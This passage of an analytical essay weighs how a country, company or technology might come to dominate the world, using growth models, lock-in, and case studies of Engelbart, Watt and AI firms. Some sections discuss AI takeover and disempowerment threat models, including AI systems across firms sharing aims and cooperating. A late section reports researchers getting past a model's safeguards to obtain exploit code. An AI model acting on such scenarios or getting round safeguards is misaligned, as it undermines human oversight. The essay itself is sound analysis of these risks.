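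When two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects growth to speed up once machines can do nearly all human work, because a country can then spend its output on making more workers, which produce more output. Most economists do not expect a large acceleration. In his simplest model a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives:

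Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose one economy begins with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they don't trade with each other. The last column is calculated with the leader growing at 3% a year at the start, which makes the follower's starting rate 2%.

| kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Years passed |
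|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 20 |
| 0.016 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 32 |
| 0.0166 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 33.2 |

For 20 years the leader's share rises slowly enough that an observer might think little of it. In the last 14 months its output grows tenfold. Shortly afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. The argument holds only if this happens late. If growth levelled off when the leader's output reached 150, the leader would have 69% of the total and still face a large competitor.

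The first difficulty Davidson considers is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times as large, and by the same formula they would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's can. That ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States a 73% share, close to the 70% that Davidson gives. Britain is a weak precedent, however, because multiplying a very small share, as it did, is easier than taking most of the total, and it never produced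 much more than a tenth of the world's output. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already have more than half between them, so an alliance could start with a majority without any such rise.

No country is self-sufficient. The United States could not make advanced chips without foreign machines, and reinventing them would take time. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained of world output, and could threaten to stop trading in order to get terms that preserved its lead. The loss might also be brief, because an economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold fall in about 19 months.

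This answer depends on both sides losing the same proportion. If the leader starts with 60 and falls to a third of that, while the others start with 40 and fall only to half, each side ends up with 20 and the leader loses its majority. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one, and a gradual separation would give the leader time to replace its most important imports first.

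Davidson worries most about the spread of technology. Other countries can copy what the leading country had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A competitor can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own AI on another AI's answers. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German firms might use American AI to redesign German machines, and the new robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He expects that only a small group that had seized power, or an alliance determined to leave authoritarian countries behind, would make such an effort.

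Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how quickly other countries could copy the leader's products. He argued that if AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson asked why the other countries would not use AI to copy it too. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make copying much faster, but said he was thinking of a period when only one country had such AI. Their main disagreement was about how long that period would last and whether the leader would sell its best AI to others during it.

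Davidson's last objection is that success would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, any 51 of them could form a trading group and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson finds this less convincing for a single country, whose government can stop half its economy from breaking away, or for an alliance with a strong common ideology. Some members might also take the risk, as people who stage coups do.

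### A single company

Davidson adds an appendix on whether one company could outgrow the world, a scenario similar to Hanson's UberTool but with better tools. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the available computing power, or by lobbying against or sabotaging its competitors.

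It would then have nearly all the world's best mental labour but very few factories. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can build more of itself, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the equipment doubles every month, it grows to:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

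That is more than everyone else has. But Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later wrote that he now found faster doubling more plausible, since the company's AI might already be far beyond human ability by then.

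A company could avoid sales that helped its competitors more easily than a country could. But its government would have an army and good reason to be alarmed. Davidson considers the outcome plausible but unlikely. Monthly doubling would have to begin almost immediately and continue for most of a year without the government intervening.

### What a thirty-year lead is worth

An actor whose technology is far enough ahead may not need most of the world's output to gain control. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best wooden fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. No state ever had such a lead over its contemporaries, because several industrial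 powers advanced together and kept each other in check.

If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial revolution, a lead equivalent to 30 years at the earlier pace would take between about four months and three years to build. Kokotajlo thinks a project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, provided it used what others published and kept its own work secret. Suppose nine projects each make ten discoveries a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and publishes none. After a year the secretive project can use 102 discoveries and the others only 90, although it made less than an eighth of the total. He put the chance at 30% or more that some project in such a world would gain the ability to take over.

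Britain tried something similar and failed. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machinery, but people smuggled the knowledge out. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. By 1900 both the United States and Germany made more steel than Britain did. Kokotajlo accepts this example but thinks a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project would. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States did.

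Secrecy also costs money. Christiano objected that a project that sells nothing has less to spend on research than competitors that sell products, and would soon fall behind in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, a fund that was large enough at the start is worth only an eighth as much after three years, relative to everyone else's spending. Kokotajlo found this partly convincing, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A company could also sell the use of its AI while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.

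Even a thirty-year lead in technology might not give lasting control. One reader pointed out that a modern army sent back in time would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that nobody then could make. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where many of the weapons facing the Americans in 2001 dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The United States defeated the Taliban government within weeks, but withdrew 20 years later as the Taliban returned to power.

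### Does dominance have to last?

Some definitions require control to be permanent, or nearly so. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order becomes entrenched, meaning it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

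Researchers have described several ways AI could make control last. Rulers have always needed generals, officials and soldiers who might turn against them, as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857. Loyal machines could replace these people. Strikes and refusals to fight would also lose their force if rulers no longer needed people's labour. Leaders die, and their successors often want something else, but an AI system could go on applying the same values indefinitely. A society might also come to depend so heavily on one system that it had no alternative to return to.

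Davidson gives an economic version. A country far ahead in technology will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others will then catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the country had 90% of world output when the rest became usable, and claimed 90% of the resources in space, its temporary lead in technology would become a lasting lead in resources. It might claim more than 90% if the first to arrive could keep others out.

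Entrenchment is a sensible condition for Stead and Hobbs, who want to identify the worst risks, but it is too strict as a general test of dominance. Every empire so far has ended or shrunk, so nothing in history would meet it. The East India Company's rule in Bengal was reversible, and Parliament eventually ended it, but only after people had starved in the famine of 1770.

We also can't tell from the present whether a position is entrenched. Suppose one dominant firm has a 5% chance of losing its position each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first will last 20 years on average and the second 1,000. The first has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and the second a 98% chance, so a firm that has lasted that long could easily be either kind. The chance of lasting a century is 0.6% for the first and 90% for the second.

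It therefore seems better to count dominance as dominance even if it can be reversed, and to say separately how long it has lasted, who could end it and what they would lose by doing so. Vitali and colleagues' ranking, which used data from 2007, listed the investment bank Lehman Brothers as the world's 34th most powerful holder of corporate control, but the bank went bankrupt in September 2008.

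## When a technology spreads but no one controls it

A company or country that hopes to outgrow the world has to keep its best technology to itself. If a company instead sells its AI to many buyers, the copies do not form a strategic unit. Grace noted in 2014 that this is true even if the copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity. She added that new technologies usually end up with many owners.

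Suppose human workers produce 100 units of output, AI systems produce 900, and 1,000 firms each run an equal number of the systems. AI then accounts for 90% of all output, but each firm's systems account for only 0.09%. The smaller figure is the better guide to strategic advantage because it covers only systems that act together. It could rise to 90% without any change in output if the systems across all the firms turned out to share aims of their own and began to cooperate. An observer therefore has to know whose aims the systems serve as well as how much they produce.

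Grace used writing as an example of a technology not worth hoarding. Someone who kept a script secret could make private notes but could not send a letter or leave instructions for an official. Among 100 people who can write, there are 4,950 possible pairs of correspondents, compared with one pair among two people. An inventor who wanted power would have needed literate helpers and could hardly have stopped them from teaching others.

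On one view, a technology that nobody controls can never dominate, because only agents can. On another, it dominates once people can no longer do without it. It might also dominate by shifting events towards outcomes that nobody chose.

### Can a tool have power?

One argument that a technology can never dominate the world is that dominating others means getting them to serve one's aims, and a technology such as the steam engine has no aims. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, anyone who says that a machine rules the world should look for the people who built it, bought it or failed to regulate it.

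Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that this no longer fits some AI systems, which they want to treat as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They point to systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades with little human involvement. Their claim is about what the systems do, and they leave open whether any AI is conscious.

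These examples don't settle the matter. A bank can replace a system whose decisions it dislikes, so the power over borrowers still seems to belong to the bank. But the view that only agents dominate implies that nobody would be dominated if everyone followed a course that all of them disliked and none could change, even though they would hardly be free.

### Standards that nobody owns

If dependence is enough for dominance, technical standards are good candidates, because people often have to use them and many have no owner. Computers on the internet find each other by numbered addresses. The addressing system that engineers introduced in 1981 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. In the 1990s, engineers published a replacement that allows vastly more, but some thirty years later only about half of Google's users connect through it. Each network keeps supporting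 the old system because other networks still use it, not because any company makes it do so.

A small model shows why a standard can outlast a better rival. Let a standard be worth 10 to each user for its own quality, plus up to 20 depending on the share of other people who use it. The rival's quality is 12. While everyone uses the old standard, each person gets 30, and someone who switches alone gets only 12. If a share x of people use the rival, switching pays when:

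12 + 20x > 10 + 20(1 − x), which means x > 0.45

People would get 32 units each if they all moved together, but nobody wants to move until 45% of the others have. Economists call this lock-in. It is wasteful only if the 2 units each person would gain outweigh the burden of moving.

The best-known dispute about lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the world had settled on a poor layout by accident. QWERTY came from typewriters of the 1870s, whose type bars tended to jam. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. QWERTY had become the standard by the mid-1890s, even though better machines had by then made jamming less of a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten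 days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy study had measured its two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. With further practice, they improved less than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Other comparisons found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that no one had shown QWERTY to be a costly mistake.

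David's critics have the stronger argument about keyboards. Most computers now let users change the layout for free, and the reader of an email can't tell which layout the sender used. Few people switch, which suggests that the gain from a different layout isn't worth the practice. David's general point is easier to defend, because the internet's addressing system shows that a standard can persist after almost every expert has agreed to replace it.

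QWERTY is the standard keyboard layout in English-speaking countries, but people could easily do without it, as they could without paper clips. Their reluctance to switch is therefore poor evidence that they depend on it.

People can depend on a technology without losing their influence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes in the case of AI. A modern city could not survive long without electricity, but its inhabitants still decide what to use it for. It is reasonable to call electricity dominant in this case if "dominant" means only that the city needs it.

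### The first replicator

In *The First World Takeover* (2008), Yudkowsky gives an example of steering that involves neither people nor a plan. He describes a universe in which stars formed and burned for nine billion years, but longer-lasting stars did not pass on whatever had made them last. How common something was depended on how often it formed by accident and how long it survived.

A molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that helped one another form, began to produce copies. Yudkowsky supposes that the chance of such a pattern forming was 10⁻³⁰ and that it made 10¹⁰ copies, so the chance of finding it somewhere rose to 10⁻²⁰. All the copies together would still have weighed less than any mountain. He thinks the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. A few faulty copies replicated better than the original, their descendants varied in turn, and improvements accumulated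 for the first time.

Yudkowsky asked in what sense the first replicating molecule took over the world, since the Earth's rock still far outweighs everything alive. He answered that the future of the universe came to depend on that molecule, while the exact state of its neighbours made almost no difference. The molecule matters less on this test of contingency if another replicator would have appeared ten million years later, because the first then brought life forward by only about a quarter of 1% of life's history so far. But Yudkowsky thinks replicators must be extremely improbable, because otherwise life would be common among the stars.

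Life has already taken over the Earth's surface, but a reader fairly objected that it has not yet changed anything beyond that, and that nobody had explained how it would shape the universe. That part of the claim is a forecast. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Hanson observes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He thinks the gains from farming and industry were much less unequal, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. A village could copy its neighbour's crops, so farming spread across most of the world without leaving the first farmers in charge of it.

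Other readers of the 2008 debate thought humanity was already in the middle of a takeover. One suggested treating all of civilisation, people and computers together, as a single mind already undergoing an intelligence explosion. Another agreed that "the 'foom' is now" and worried that society as a whole might not act as if it valued human life.

Yudkowsky replied that humanity is exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but that it doesn't seem fast to us. He proposed keeping the word "foom" for things that go very fast relative to the observer. A reader objected that, by that definition, an explosion would always be about a dozen doublings ahead of anyone growing with it. Someone else answered that this was true but not very comforting, since humans might not be the ones growing.

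Yudkowsky's reply suggests comparing the speed of a change with the time those affected need to respond. If a parliament takes five years to pass and enforce a law, an industry that doubles every 20 years will have grown by 19%, and one that doubles every year will be 32 times as large, though the growth could look gradual to the people running either industry.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

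*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control to AI even if no person or machine set out to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. AI could remove that need, which would in turn weaken people's ability to steer them.

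In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because employers need them. Firms that let AI make decisions might outcompete firms that wait for human approval, and people would have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

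Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to survive, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going. The closest example so far, a harmless one, is Sydney, a moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Newspapers wrote about Sydney, the text ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

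States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and respond less to them, and Kulveit and colleagues think the same might happen to governments funded by taxes on AI companies. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

Using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, it protects people's incomes but makes them dependent on the government. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against limits on AI. According to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, people with an economic interest in AI are already turning that interest into political influence, without needing AI to do the lobbying.

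### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, objects that the economic argument neglects ownership. If machines did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax any surplus. Most people could still lose their influence, but to other people rather than to AI systems.

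Kulveit and colleagues warn that capital may not be enough to keep power. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out rich. But other people gained what the landowners lost. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if property passed to AI systems, or to organisations that no human really directs.

Defenders of the argument think that could happen through organisations. Companies and states build and run most AI systems, and an AI that faithfully served a company's growth might not serve the company's customers, workers or even shareholders. The critical notes argue that the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would be few enough to reach an agreement and would have strong reasons to avoid losing control. If their AI systems gave them truthful information, they would see the danger coming.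 The notes guess that an outcome in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

The strongest opposing case in the notes has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that plays down bad news, all of which would make agreement harder. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many competitors there are and whether people want honest AI. For now, it seems considerably more plausible that most people will lose influence than that everyone will.

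Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who expected to lose their jobs or their vote might organise, and the political conflict could slow or reverse the process long before it was complete. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and argue that competition would defeat those who held back, but they give little evidence of how often that has happened. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be.

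Matthew Barnett, commenting on Jan Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad, given that people generally accept the decline of the aristocracy. This is a reasonable question about values, but the answer would not affect the size of the loss.

### What would show it happening?

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, a separate AI share, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material comes from AI, and how many people form close relationships with it. For the state, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security. The website *Tracking AI Influence* has begun to collect such figures.

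Most of these indicators measure use, which can rise without any loss of control. A parliament that lets AI draft its bills may still reject them. Labour's share of GDP could also fall because human shareholders were taking more.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) come closer to measuring control in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They examine how small decisive coalitions can be, who belongs to them and how they are distributed. These coalitions are much like the winning groups in Banzhaf's method. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take a third, they can decide without any human, and the two remaining humans can no longer decide anything on their own.

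Counting committee seats would miss AI that chooses which proposals the committee sees. Moon and Boudreaux list this agenda control as a separate way for people to lose influence. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to humans, which requires keeping people who still know how to make them.

The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

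Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. The study mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. It can't show whether humanity is losing influence over governments or markets, because people who use chatbots wisely can still lose their jobs to them.

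Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Companies that train AI on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse by giving people what they seem to want. Some of those users, however, may sincerely have preferred to let someone else decide.

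## The same innovators and firms judged by each criterion

Who came closest to taking over the world depends on the criterion, because a technology can spread without anyone controlling it, and its inventor may get almost nothing from it. The table gives verdicts on each innovator or firm at the height of its success, with one main fact for each verdict. OpenAI and Anthropic represent the leading AI developers because Google has its own row.

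| | Capture | Market hold | Use | Ideas | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart | Almost none: no royalties from the mouse | None: the patent expired before most people had a mouse | High for the mouse, very low for his full system | High, but little of his main purpose survived | None |
| Boulton and Watt | High until 1800: a third of customers' coal savings | Moderate: about a fifth of the steam engines built in eighteenth-century Britain | Low by 1800, high later | High: later engines kept Watt's separate condenser | None: needed the courts to collect its fees |
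| East India Company | Unsteady: taxed Bengal but needed a state loan in 1773 | High: a legal monopoly of English trade with Asia | Moderate: supplied all of Britain's legal tea | Low: gave English the term "civil service" | High in India, none over Parliament |
| Microsoft | High: $102 billion profit in the year to June 2025 | High: over 90% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs in the 1990s | High: Windows runs on over a billion devices | Moderate: popularised an interface that others invented | Low: lost its monopoly case |
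| Google | High: $100 billion profit in 2024 | High: about 90% of American web searches | High: over 1 billion people a month use its Gemini app alone | High: most chatbots use its 2017 transformer design | Low: a judge ordered it to share search data |
| Nvidia | High: keeps over 70% of sales after production costs | High: 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026 | High but indirect: most people reach its chips through cloud services | Moderate: opened graphics chips to general computing | Low: Washington limits its sales to China |
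| Leading AI developers | None yet: both make losses | Moderate: most users could switch within a day | High: OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users | Too early to judge | Low: Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order |

These grades are rough, and "high" does not mean the same amount of power in every column. The East India Company is the only entry that ruled people, yet few people today do anything because of its ideas. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia keep enormous profits and have a strong hold on a market, but courts or governments have overruled all three. Engelbart has the lowest grade for money and one of the highest for influence on how people work at a desk.

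### Engelbart's devices and his purpose

Douglas Engelbart had been a radar technician in the US Navy, so he could easily imagine people working with a computer through a screen. This was an unusual idea in the early 1950s, when most computers printed their results or punched them on cards. He thought the world's problems were growing more complicated faster than people's ability to deal with them was improving. In 1957 he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, and in 1962 he set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force.

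Engelbart argued that people's ability to solve problems depends on their language, tools, methods and training as well as their brains, and that changing one of these can change the others. To show the effect of tools, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. He asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything better to write with. He thought better tools could improve people's thinking. He proposed to start with computer programmers, because they could use each improvement to build the next one. This loop reminded Hanson of UberTool.

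The Defense Department's research agency and NASA paid for much of the work. In 1964 Engelbart's colleague Bill English built the first mouse, a wooden block that rolled on two metal wheels. The team compared it with other pointing devices, such as a light pen and a joystick. Experienced users selected text fastest and most accurately with the mouse.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the whole system, NLS, for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco, and the audience gave him a standing ovation. The computer was about 30 miles away at SRI, and the team sent the pictures by microwave. Engelbart kept one hand on the mouse and the other on a keyset, a small device with five keys that he pressed in combinations to type letters. He wrote a shopping list, sorted it into categories and jumped from one linked passage to another. Then his colleague Bill Paxton, who was at SRI,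 appeared on the screen, and the two men worked on the same text while they talked.

SRI applied for a patent on the mouse in 1967 and received it in 1970. SRI owned the patent because Engelbart was its employee, and he never received royalties. He later recalled hearing that SRI had licensed the mouse to Apple for about $40,000. The patent expired in 1987, when few office workers had a mouse. By then manufacturers had already replaced the mouse's two wheels with a rolling ball, which the patent did not cover.

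One manufacturer, Logitech, had made a billion mice by the end of 2008. If each was worth one dollar more to its buyer than it cost, the total gain was $1 billion. Apple's $40,000 was 0.004% of that, and Engelbart's own share was zero. He did win a $500,000 prize for inventors in 1997, more than twelve times what he thought Apple had paid.

His laboratory had some influence for a few years after the demonstration. In October 1969 SRI received the first message on the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and the laboratory ran the network's information centre. But from 1971 English and several other engineers left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Many of them wanted to build small computers for individuals, while Engelbart preferred a large one that a group could share. After his sponsors withdrew, SRI sold NLS in the late 1970s to Tymshare, which rented out computer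 time. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984 and showed little interest in the system. Engelbart left in 1986 and spent much of the rest of his life looking for someone to fund his original plan.

The people who moved to Xerox took the mouse with them, and it reached the public through Apple and Microsoft. It might have reached the public without any of them, because the German company Telefunken was advertising a mouse with a rolling ball in October 1968, two months before Engelbart's demonstration. Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in 1965 while working on linked documents of his own. The mouse and hypertext therefore probably have low contingency, but hardly anyone else would have pursued Engelbart's wider plan in the same form.

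The interface designer Bret Victor (2013) argues in *A few words on Doug Engelbart* that that plan did not spread with the devices. He says calling Engelbart the inventor of the mouse is like crediting the inventor of writing with the pencil. He also denies that Engelbart invented hypertext or video conferencing in the modern sense, because Engelbart wanted people to think together about urgent problems, and today's versions serve other purposes.

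Victor's best example is that Engelbart and Paxton each had their own pointer on the screen in the 1968 demonstration. Victor explains that Engelbart designed the whole system for groups, and people who are discussing something on a blackboard all need to be able to point at it. The film may remind viewers today of screen sharing, in which two people usually have to take turns with one pointer. Victor writes that "Engelbart hated our present-day systems", which assume a single user and had sharing added afterwards.

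Some of the purpose has arguably come back. People now write documents together online, each with a separate cursor, and were already doing so when Victor wrote. He could answer that most of these documents are ordinary office work, and that the same feature can serve a different purpose. But this answer makes his claim hard to test, because any surviving part of Engelbart's system could be dismissed as serving the wrong purpose. A fairer test would be whether groups solve difficult problems better than they did in 1962, and how much of any improvement comes from shared computer tools, but nobody has measured this.

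Engelbart may also have asked too much of his users. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay's remark that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. The essay accepts that this explains why the mass market ignored him, but asks why professionals, who do learn difficult skills, ignored him too. Its answer is that employers care about how well people and machines perform together, and often find it cheaper to put the knowledge into the machine. Banks, for example, built so much knowledge into their trading software that staff needed less skill to price and trade derivatives.

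Gene Golovchinsky, a reader of the essay, replied that a difficult task doesn't require a difficult tool. Flying takes great skill, but a plane's controls shouldn't make it harder. This is right in principle, but Engelbart's equipment partly supports Kay. A beginner can use a mouse within minutes, while the keyset takes much longer to learn. Engelbart showed both in the same demonstration, and only the mouse caught on.

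### Watt's share of the coal savings

James Watt made far more money from his invention than Engelbart did from his. In 1769 he patented the separate condenser, which let a steam engine work without heating and cooling its cylinder at every stroke. In 1775 he went into business with the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, and Parliament passed a special act that extended the patent to 1800.

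A mine that wanted one of Boulton and Watt's pumping engines paid for the parts and construction, and then paid the partners a third of what it saved on coal compared with an older engine. Suppose the older engine burned £1,200 of coal a year and Watt's did the same work with about £500. Of the £700 saved, the partners would take £233 and the mine would keep £467. By 1790 Watt had received about £76,000 in royalties over eleven years, which made him rich.

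A third of the saving is nearly five times the 7% that Nordhaus estimated American innovators keep at first. But the payments stopped when the patent expired in 1800, while the saving continued. At a 5% discount rate, the partners' share of the whole gain would be about 24% if mines had gone on using the same number of engines forever. If use had grown by 3% a year, their share would be about 13%, because more of the gain would have come after 1800.

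Boulton and Watt had built about 500 engines by 1800. This was only about a fifth of the steam engines built in Britain during the century, because coal mines had plenty of cheap fuel and often bought the older type. The partners also depended on the state to enforce payment. Mine owners in Cornwall stopped paying them in the 1790s, and they could not recover most of the money until the courts upheld their patent in 1799, a year before it expired.

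### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Unlike Watt, the two best-known AI developers have so far spent more than they have received. Anthropic made an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's operating loss for its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost in its entire history, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

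At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The OpenAI figure is less reliable because it comes from anonymous sources and companies can calculate such rates differently. The two figures equal only about 0.06% and 0.05% of world GDP.

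OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users but earns only about $42 a year per user, even counting all its revenue from businesses. Anthropic earns more in total because it has concentrated on companies that pay for its models. OpenAI would probably rank first by users, but Anthropic ranks first by revenue.

Investors expect much larger profits later. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The next day the shares opened at $111.50, for a valuation of $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). By 4 December they were 45% above the original price, and the company was valued at about $2.2 trillion.

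Investors who wanted a 5% return and expected no growth would pay that much only for a company with a profit of $110 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's present sales. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it seeks in a new funding round, and Forlini reports that it is still having trouble raising the money.

Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. It must spend $70 billion of that in the next twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To meet these commitments, it has to keep selling its products or raising money, which leaves it less free to act than its valuation suggests. Its shareholders don't fully control it either. Ortutay explains that a separate trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public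 purpose, will be able to elect or remove most of the board.

### The export controls of June 2026

A large valuation also does little to protect a company from a government that can stop it from selling. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive computer security. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to both, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals wherever they lived, including those among its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

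The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

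Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports of serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

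Dahl's formula measures how much power the government had over Anthropic in this matter. Anthropic had launched the models three days before the order, so it was very unlikely to withdraw them for its own reasons. It also had no practical way to refuse the order, because its offices, bank accounts and most senior staff are within reach of American courts and police. If the chance that it would withdraw the models without an order was 2%, and the chance that it would obey an order was 98%, the government's power was the difference, 0.96. These probabilities are guesses, but any reasonable ones would give a result close to 1.

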